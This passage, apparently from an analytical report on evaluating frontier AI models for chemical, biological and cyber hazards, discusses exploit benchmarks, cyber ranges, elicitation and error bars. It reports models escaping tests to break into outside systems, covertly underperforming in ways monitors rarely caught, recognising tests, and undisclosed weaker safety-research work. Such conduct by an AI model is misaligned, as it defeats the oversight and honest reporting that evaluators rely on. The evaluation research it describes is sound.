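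Anthropic may have taken a step in this direction. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company's November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 included one scenario about rare-earth metals and another about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in the rare-earth scenario, 14 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Processing rare earths involves a good deal of chemistry, so the scenario could be a harmless proxy, but participants' opinions cannot replace a comparison with a control group.

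Governments could help with the parts of chemical testing that companies cannot safely do. There is a precedent in the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. To protect secrets, it gives the company only high-level results and guidance. A similar arrangement for chemistry would let specialists use realistic tasks, although outsiders would have to take the results on trust. Gupta and colleagues note that guidance on AI misuse from the US standards agency NIST includes an appendix on chemical and biological risks. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has set up a temporary working group on AI. The OPCW has long experience of testing chemical skill safely, since it regularly checks whether laboratories can identify relevant substances in prepared samples.

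### The case for putting biology first

OpenAI and Anthropic justify their focus on biology by the scale of the possible harm. A chemical attack affects the people exposed to it, while a pandemic could spread around the world. Specialists and testing time are scarce, so it makes sense to use them where a mistake would do the most harm.

Chemical attacks, however, are much more common than biological ones. The database records 214 uses of a chemical agent and 23 of a biological one. Eleven of the chemical attacks caused 100 or more casualties, and none of the biological attacks did. States matter too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that frontier models could accelerate them.

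The greater frequency of chemical attacks is not enough on its own to change the ranking. If a serious chemical attack would harm 1,000 people and a pandemic would harm a million, the chemical attack would have to be 1,000 times as likely to produce the same expected harm. Past chemical attacks outnumber biological ones by only about nine to one. The record of 89 plots includes no biological catastrophe, but that is also weak evidence about an event that would be both rare and enormous.

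Biology probably does deserve more of the testing effort, but that is no reason to think that biology tests can measure chemical hazards. Developers would also probably learn more from the first good chemical uplift trial than from another set of biology questions on which models already beat experts.

For now, the joint category limits the harm from testing chemistry less. Once a model's biology scores trigger stronger safeguards, those can cover chemistry too. For example, the filters on Claude Fable 5 screen for both chemical and biological requests and send them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). This protection is weakest at the higher thresholds, which developers say their models have not reached. At those thresholds, developers can decide against extra chemical safeguards because of a reassuring biology result,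 even if the model's chemical skills are well ahead of its biological ones.

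## Measuring cyberattack ability

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so testers can have a model carry out a complete attack on a harmless target. Testers in biology and chemistry have to rely instead on written questions, plans on paper or safe laboratory work. A computer can also check whether the attack worked, usually as in capture-the-flag puzzles, where the model has to return hidden text, or a flag, that only a successful intruder could read. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check. Easy checking has therefore probably made models' cyber ability improve faster, as well as making it easier to measure.

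Automatic grading can still go wrong. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a test of finding flaws in large programs, reports that simpler automatic graders discard valid results. OpenAI ran a version of this test and found that even the test's public grader could not trace flaws to the faulty code accurately enough. OpenAI added an AI agent to review each solution, but this gave up some of the certainty of a mechanical check.

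A larger problem is that tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult or harmful. Real networks have staff and software watching for intruders, and an attacker has to navigate a network that nobody designed as a test. Test scores also don't reflect the value of the target. A model gets the same credit for breaking into a test server whether the equivalent real server would hold trivial data or a hospital's records.

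### Puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles are the least realistic kind of test because each one isolates a single skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does. At the end of 2024, models failed most professional-level puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since become the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a set of these puzzles, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI has retired its own puzzle set because models were scoring close to the maximum.

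The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to learn more from its puzzles by measuring how long they take people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

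Those two models also reached the limit of what the method can measure. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Without that limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the rest. The trend is decent evidence of rapid progress, but the latest horizons are too uncertain to support an exact figure.

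### Simulated company networks

A real intruder has to carry out many steps in order, across many machines. Evaluators use cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks, to test whether a model can do this. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete success. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, succeeded once in 10 attempts in a joint American and British test. That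 success matters because Moonshot later published the model's weights, and no developer can monitor what people do with their own copies.

The results depend heavily on how long testers let a model work. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who described the range, gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models were still completing more steps as they approached that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues reused these data alongside six other tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They found that newer models generally gain more from a large budget, so a test with a small fixed budget can increasingly understate progress. The average of 22 steps applies to a particular budget, and an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might get further.

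A range is more informative than a puzzle because partial progress shows where a model gets stuck. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a site with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

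Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. The testers give the model its first foothold, so it doesn't have to trick an employee or find an exposed machine. Nobody is defending the network, and setting off alarms doesn't count against the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. Ten attempts on one network measure how reliably a model can beat that network, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on a different one.

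Some simple arithmetic suggests how much an alert defender could matter. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and that any alarm ends the attack. A model that never made a technical mistake would then get through only 19% of the time, because

0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

If each step carried a 1% chance of detection, the model would get through 72% of the time. These figures are not forecasts, because real defenders miss alarms and a careful attacker would choose quieter steps. But a test without defenders can't distinguish a model with a 1% chance of detection per step from one with a 5% chance.

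Some evidence suggests that models are weak at stealth. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra succeeded every time at short simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at tasks that required evading detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% on the evasion tasks, so this skill barely improved, although most others did improve. The comparison is rough because the set has only 22 tasks across three skills. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used AI agents to defend the network, which significantly reduced attackers' success. AISI plans to add active defences to its own ranges. It has also run several models against a copy of its own computer systems, with the same detection tools, and every model found weaknesses worth fixing.

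### Flaws in real software

The most realistic tests use software that people rely on. In May 2026, two groups published tests of exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Both groups' tests include flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 V8 flaws and divides the path from flaw to attack into 16 graded steps. The lowest steps only require reaching the faulty code or crashing the program. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any command. Lee and Brumley object that many earlier tests counted a crash as success, though causing a crash is far easier than taking control. For the intermediate steps, their grader creates a new random secret each time and checks whether the model's attack can retrieve it, so the model can't pass by claiming success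 or repeating an old answer.

In the first results, the eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got much further, and it did so on just one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on a broad set of 898 flaws from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an attack that captures a flag, with no partial credit. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Switching the defences on reduced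 success substantially but did not eliminate it.

By September 2026 scores were much higher. The table combines figures from OpenAI's launch announcement (*GPT-6 Astra*), the model's system card and Irregular. OpenAI tested the models without their production safeguards.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
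| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| FrontierCyber (attacking current products) | 38% | 15% |

The ExploitBench scores in the first row include partial credit. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw and counts every step that it achieves in any of them, with full marks for code execution. A model that achieved code execution for half the flaws and completed 9 of the 16 steps for the rest would score about 78%, so Sol's 78.5% doesn't mean that it took control in 78.5% of cases. The ExploitGym scores can't be compared with those from May, because OpenAI used a later version with 869 tasks and no time limit. The gap between Astra and Sol is more informative, since both took the test under the same conditions.

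### Guarding against memorised answers

Another weakness of Astra's perfect score is that the flaws in ExploitBench are public, as are many accounts of how to exploit them, so answers can leak into training data just as they can with published biology questions. OpenAI found a clear case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw a task specified, then recalled a different flaw from memory and used it to take control. ExploitBench's mechanical checks can confirm that a model has taken control, but not that it used the specified flaw. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to catch this kind of shortcut, though the judge can also make mistakes.

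OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, so that models whose training data ended earlier could not have memorised the answers. Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April, according to The Indian Express. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, which must come from applying its general knowledge of such flaws, unless it found the answers during the test.

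Memory probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The newer test measures whether a model achieves code execution, so it presumably gives no credit for partial progress. It also includes attacks on official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit fully. Sol's 5.5% is too low because the test stops a model after 300 turns, and under looser limits Sol scored 11.5%. Astra's score was still more than three times as high as that, on flaws that neither model is likely to have seen, which is better evidence of progress than the perfect score.

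In the new test, Astra sometimes used previously unknown flaws in its attacks, two in all. This makes the score a less exact measure of what a model can do with a given flaw, though finding new flaws is the more worrying skill.

SRE-Bench instead avoids memorised answers by using 19 programs that its makers wrote privately. This works only while the programs stay private. Testers who use recent flaws have to keep replacing them, because the set goes out of date with each new model.

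### Attacks on current products

In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the testers tell the model where the flaw is. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model a current product and a goal, with no planted flaw and no guarantee that a solution exists. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest group.

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were poor. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, but did better on the hard (39%) than on the medium (30%). Human experts' predictions are evidently not a reliable guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, so it would be risky to treat failure on the hardest group as a firm limit on a model's ability.

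OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework.

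Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without public internet access and on different targets. One of Irregular's successes was against a browser with an important layer of protection turned off. In tests like these, the target's exact configuration matters as much as which product it is.

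### RAND's trial with people

The tests above measure what a model can do alone. AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much models help people with limited skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, some novices and others with a technical background. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Each participant attempted three chains of tasks that simulated complete attacks.

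On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither speed gain was statistically significant, and the differences in completion generally were not either.

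These results are weak evidence that AI helps and even weaker evidence that it doesn't. If novices made up half the sample, each group had only about 40 of them, and the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be around 20 points either way. The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower than it should. The models' safeguards also hindered the AI group. Half of its members met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three more messages to get past them.

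Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. They suggest that it helped more by giving people basic skills or the motivation to continue than by assisting with every later step. If so, AI may lead more people to attempt attacks even if it does little to improve their skill, and comparing success rates would miss this.

The trial also predates agents that can complete The Last Ones. A person using such an agent may need to supply little more than a goal and network access, so a trial in which people do most of the work could greatly understate the help available now. Repeating the trial with agents from 2026 would be more useful than enlarging the original.

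### What containment costs

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into outside systems, and AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. Tests that more closely resemble real attacks can do more harm if the model acts outside the test environment.

AISI had given its agents open internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests under permissive conditions, which also include turning off some safety filters, to learn what models could do in an attacker's hands. Anthropic said in its account of the incidents that it stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an automatic monitor that ends a task when a model tries aggressively to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online.

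On 9 October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that models had also misused live websites during other kinds of work. The suspension will last until the company can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic dropped some public tests and moved others offline.

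Real attackers can use the internet to read manuals, download tools and research a company's staff. A model tested offline has only what it learned in training and what the testers have installed, so its score may understate what it could do for an attacker. A monitor that can stop a task could also make the score too low. When the task is to break out of a protected system, the monitor may struggle to tell a good attempt from a real escape, and counting the tasks it stops as failures would lower the score.

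Isolation also helps measurement, because an offline model can't look up a published attack and the test conditions don't change when websites do. The updated version of ExploitGym runs offline partly to prevent cheating. The loss of realism is probably small for a narrow task, such as exploiting a given flaw, if the testers provide the right tools and manuals. It is larger for whole operations, which often begin with research on the target and depend on servers elsewhere.

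Testers can recover some of that realism without putting outsiders at risk, for example by building an imitation internet inside the test or copying a real organisation's systems, as AISI did with its own. They can also allow web access under close supervision, as OpenAI did for Astra's attacks on the browser and operating system. Experts must then supervise for many hours, so this is practical for only a few targets.

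### Calibrating the tests against real attacks

Calibrating a cyber test would mean finding out how much extra harm goes with a higher score. Biology has almost no attacks to learn from, whereas cybercrime happens every day. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the calculation. For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h,

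where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm from a success.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a new model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $32 million. A cyber range provides evidence only about the success rate, and only for undefended networks. The number of attempts depends on how many criminals use the model, and the harm per success depends on whom they attack. Anterola and colleagues use results from The Last Ones as the best public proxy for a model's ability, but they acknowledge that the success rates and numbers of attacks in their risk model are illustrative assumptions.

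Data on real attacks are not yet good enough to replace those assumptions. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. Because the total is so uncertain, the effect of one new model would be very hard to detect.

A more detailed comparison would have to link particular attacks to particular models. Developers can see what people ask their models to do but seldom learn whether an attack succeeded, while victims see the damage but may not know which tools the attacker used. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that combines the two kinds of information. It would help most with models that companies run on their own servers, since nobody keeps central records of how people use downloaded models.

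Researchers can more easily check whether a skill carries over from a test to real software. Google offers a $10,000 reward for the first working attack on each flaw in ExploitBench, and the runs behind *SEC-bench Pro* uncovered three new flaws and earned a $20,000 reward. A payment from the software's maker is good evidence that a finding is real, but not evidence about harm, because nobody was trying to stop the researchers.

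Real incidents can also show that a test underestimates what AI agents can do, for example if agents break into well-defended companies but score badly on a cyber range with defenders. A lack of known incidents is much less informative, because successful attacks may go unnoticed and safeguards may be keeping attackers from using the strongest models.

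## Getting a model to show its full ability

A test score depends partly on how testers set up the test. In the cyber ranges, for example, models completed more steps of an attack when they could use more tokens. OpenAI therefore describes GPT-6 Astra's results as a lower bound on its abilities, but that is true only if leaked answers or unintended shortcuts have not inflated the results.

### Removing refusals

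A model's score depends on how testers count its refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 15.0% of the questions on TroubleshootingBench. Its score is 48.4% if refusals count as wrong, 57.0% if they are left out, and 63.5% if they count as right. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Counting them as right, as OpenAI does, gives a cautious upper figure but makes models harder to compare, because a model's score can rise just because it refuses more. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to its safety training, not to greater ability.

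Testing a safeguards-off model avoids this guesswork, but that version may differ from the ordinary one in other ways. On OpenAI's test of how well models predict the effects of changes to a human protein, the safeguards-off version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On the coronavirus test, the safeguards-off version scored higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. These differences may be due to chance, but they are a good reason to test both versions and report the higher score.

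Developers also use filters that are separate from the model, and testers need to turn those off. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes the difficulties of independent evaluators who had to test the model with its filters on. When Anthropic's own apps passed a flagged prompt to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, they recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who connected their own software to the model got a refusal instead, unless they chose to retry the prompt on Opus 4.8. The resulting scores could reflect the abilities of two models and the strictness of a filter.

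### Prompts, tools and time

Even a simple prompt can raise a score. When Claude Opus 5 stopped early on ExploitBench, Anthropic had the testing software tell it to keep trying. This raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 steps. Anthropic also extended the time limit from 5 hours to 12, so that slow reasoning would not end an attempt before the model had used its 300 turns.

Other changes have had much larger effects. Meta reported low scores on a set of cyber tests and took them as evidence that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one part from 5% to 100%. This invalidated Meta's argument, though it did not show that the models were dangerous.

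Many recent models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering. The highest setting is not always the best, so testers need to try several. Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max", according to a correction Anthropic made to the model's system card.

A limit on tokens can make a failure hard to interpret. No model has completed "Doing Life", a simulated company network with basic defences. AISI gave Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's best attempt reached step 22 of 23. AISI said that higher limits would probably improve performance, so this result is weak evidence that the model can't complete the last step.

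### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed if it can try many times. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

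The formula describes a practical benefit only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has taken control of a program, and can discard the failures. Someone with 20 plans for a laboratory procedure, one of which would work, may have no way to find it without trying them. If they can try only one and pick it at random, their chance of success is still 5%. Repeated attempts therefore matter more in cybersecurity than in most laboratory work, where each check can take days and use up materials.

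The formula also applies to a single task, not to an average over many. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9%, apparently with one attempt per task. Applied to that average, the formula predicts that Sol would solve 96% of the tasks within four attempts, but OpenAI reports only 68.7%. This is probably because Sol solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest will score 50% however many attempts it gets.

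Testers should report both the average success rate and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long cyber operations, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. An attacker who gets one chance before a defender reacts should expect a success rate closer to the average, while one who can safely practise on a copy of the target may do better.

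### Further training

Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This can teach it the required format or bring out knowledge that it seldom uses. But enough training will teach the model a new skill, and the score then shows what the model could learn to do. That score is still relevant if attackers could do the same training.

Attackers usually can't remove a model's refusals or train it on their own data if they can use it only through the developer's own service. This helps testers get more out of the model than attackers could, which is the condition Barnett and Thiergart set for ruling out misuse. The advantage largely disappears once a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can then do both.

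Showing a model earlier attempts at a task is an alternative to training that takes fewer resources. In a variant of the RNA design test, Anthropic gave each model eight scored reports from an older model's attempts, told it to improve on them, and allowed 24 hours of tool use instead of two. This is closer to how a persistent user would work than a single attempt from scratch is.

### What developers disclose

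OpenAI and Anthropic both use safeguards-off models, but not for every test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported safeguards-off results on tests of how much the model helps experts. On tests of how much it helps novices, OpenAI adjusted the ordinary model's scores for refusals. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic took the best score on each automated biology test from several versions of the model, including one with safeguards off. Taking the best score is cautious, but it also favours scores that are high by chance. If five equally able versions each had a random error of about 3 points, the best score would on average be about 3.5 points too high.

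Both companies describe the tools and limits for many individual tests in useful detail. For the RNA design test, for example, Anthropic states the time limit, token limit and hardware. They disclose less about how hard they tried to improve on the first setup that worked. OpenAI says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including prompting and additional software "where relevant", but its accounts of the biology tests don't show how much each method changed the score. Anthropic kept the setup of its older virology tests unchanged for Opus 5, except for changes needed to keep it compatible. This makes it easier to compare Opus 5 with earlier models, but a setup designed for an older model may not show a newer model's full ability.

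Anthropic also turned off its production safeguards for the cyber tests. It did not report how often the model itself still refused, so readers can't tell whether refusals lowered those scores. On ExploitBench, it used the test makers' software with small changes and did not build its own to improve scores, although a serious attacker might well build custom software.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* considers how far the model could reduce the cost of a cyberattack "if integrated into an AI system". This is the right question, because attackers will connect a model to other software. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's published setup for one set of cyber tests let the model run commands and Python code. But a list of tools doesn't show whether the testers used them well, and the setup can greatly affect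 the result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then revised it to about 0.72 after allowing several attempts.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test might not behave as it would in real use, or might even underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Evaluators estimate how often models recognise tests by searching their written reasoning for signs of it. Apollo Research found such signs in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at the highest effort setting and 41.1% at the second-highest, where the older GPT-5.5 showed them in 27.7%. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thezvi, OpenAI found still more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra.

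The true rates of test recognition may be higher. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, points out that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests without showing this in its written reasoning. Anthropic found that it could largely tell tests from real use by looking at Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity, but the distinction had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

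Most of these figures come from tests of whether a model behaves well, where recognising the test is a direct problem. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Willison (2025) noted that in October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of behaviour tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised them so often. Recognition matters less in a test of ability, because it leads to a falsely low score only if the model also holds back.

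OpenAI has shown that its models can deliberately underperform when told to, with accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, falling from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then also told the models to hide that they were underperforming, and used a second AI system to look for signs of this in their reasoning. This monitor flagged nearly all of the questions on which Sol had underperformed, but fewer than 11% of those on which Astra had. The first stage of the monitoring that OpenAI uses in practice flagged almost none for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

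That experiment shows that Astra can underperform covertly, but not that it does so of its own accord. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, though there was no evidence that this was strategic (thezvi, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found no sandbagging. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI's results suggest that such monitoring could miss it.

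Possible underperformance makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe, but it doesn't affect the conclusion from a high score, because holding back can't raise a score. No evaluator has shown that a frontier model deliberately lowered its score on a weapons test without being told to, so evaluators' ordinary failures to draw out a model's full ability are probably the larger source of error for now.

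### Whether maximum elicitation exaggerates the threat

Critics can reasonably object that few attackers would match a team of specialists with a model stripped of its safeguards, custom tools and huge computing resources. Novices in uplift trials often did worse than the models they were using. A score obtained under ideal conditions could therefore greatly overstate what a typical criminal would achieve.

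The main reply is that attackers have more time. Apollo had three days to test Astra, while an attacker may have months with a released model. Once one user finds a better prompt or builds a better tool, many others can copy it. Some methods, such as telling a model to keep trying, take no skill. Large token budgets may also be affordable. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, AISI's limit of 100 million tokens would cost $1,000.

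Attackers face obstacles that testers don't. A developer can block requests and ban accounts, which makes it difficult to experiment for months on its service, but it can't do this to someone who has downloaded the model's weights. These obstacles therefore matter most for an amateur using a well-monitored service, and least for a capable group with its own copy of a model.

The objection is also about estimating likely harm, which is a different task from ruling out a dangerous ability. If a model fails even with the best available elicitation, a developer has good reason to think less skilled users will fail too. But if it succeeds only under those conditions, the developer still needs to find out how many attackers could reproduce them. Reporting results under strong elicitation alongside results from realistic users would serve both purposes.

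### What adequate elicitation would look like

Barnett and Thiergart propose that companies justify their assumptions about elicitation too, and that outside experts review the justification. A developer's safety framework reproduced in METR's *Safety Security Framework Diff Nov 2025* (2025) requires "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques" and safety margins. Both requirements are of little use without evidence that outsiders can check.

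The most useful evidence would be a graph of the score against the number of tokens and attempts used. If the score has levelled off well below the danger threshold, more of the same effort probably won't change the conclusion. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score reflects the size of the budget as well as the model's ability. A flat line could also mean that the model lacks a necessary tool. The developer should therefore repeat the test with different prompts, tools and effort settings, and publish the weaker results as well as the best one.

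Testers should also read a sample of failed attempts and report what went wrong. Refusals, wrongly formatted answers and broken tools are problems with the test, whereas repeated scientific mistakes are better evidence of a limit in the model. Testers could check for sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability, though it would not show whether the model had held back deliberately. Outside teams could also try to beat the developer's score with the same model.

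Finally, a model's score should be below the threshold by more than attackers could plausibly raise it after release. On OpenAI's gene-therapy virus test, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.07 below the warning level. Whether that margin is safe depends on how far scores on that test have risen in the past with better prompts and tools. Developers could base the margin on evidence if they recorded those gains for each model. They could also repeat the test on released models as elicitation methods improve.

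## Statistical error and what a negative result can rule out

Even with good elicitation, a test score depends partly on luck. Different questions would have given a somewhat different score, and a second run of the same questions might too. Statisticians can estimate the size of this error, which makes it easier to deal with than a badly chosen task. The error matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because a test found nothing.

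### The margin of error on a score

If a model answers a proportion s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. About 95% of such intervals will contain the model's true average on questions of that kind. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The standard error is about 2.8 points, so the interval runs from about 50% to 61%. Claude Opus 5's score of 59% falls within that interval.

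The margin of error is wider on tests with fewer questions. On OpenAI's 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78% and the experts' consensus score was 80%. The model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way, which matters more than whether OpenAI counts four refused questions as correct.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) of Anthropic recommended reporting the standard error beside every score. Two years later, *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating standard errors, reported that the evaluation literature still largely omitted them.

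### Questions and runs that are not independent

The formula assumes that each question provides separate information. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, in groups of three about the same laboratory procedure. A model that misunderstands a procedure will probably get more than one of the questions about it wrong. For GPT-6 Astra's score of 48.4%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points. If the three answers in each group were always right or wrong together, the test would in effect have only 52 questions, and the standard error would be 6.9 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two values.

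A clustered standard error corrects for this. Miller gives it as

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. The added term is positive when answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

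Repeated runs cause a similar problem. If a model answers each question K times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

(V₁ + V₂ / K) / n,

where V₁ is the variation between questions and V₂ the variation between runs on the same question. Extra runs reduce only the second part. In an example of Miller's, asking everything twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten runs of 322 questions are therefore not 3,220 observations.

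The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range is an extreme case because all ten attempts are on one simulated network. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate on that network of anywhere from 7% to 65%. A newer version succeeded 6 times, but chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

Which statistical error to report depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, announced in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the exact questions in a test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions). A difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Hazard assessments nearly always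 need generalized accuracy, because an attacker's problems will not be the ones in the test.

NIST also tried a method that estimates each question's difficulty together with each model's ability, much as the Rasch model does. On results from 22 models on three general benchmarks, this method often gave narrower margins of error, but it required more assumptions. On one science benchmark, the difficulty that question writers had assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' answers.

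### Comparing two models question by question

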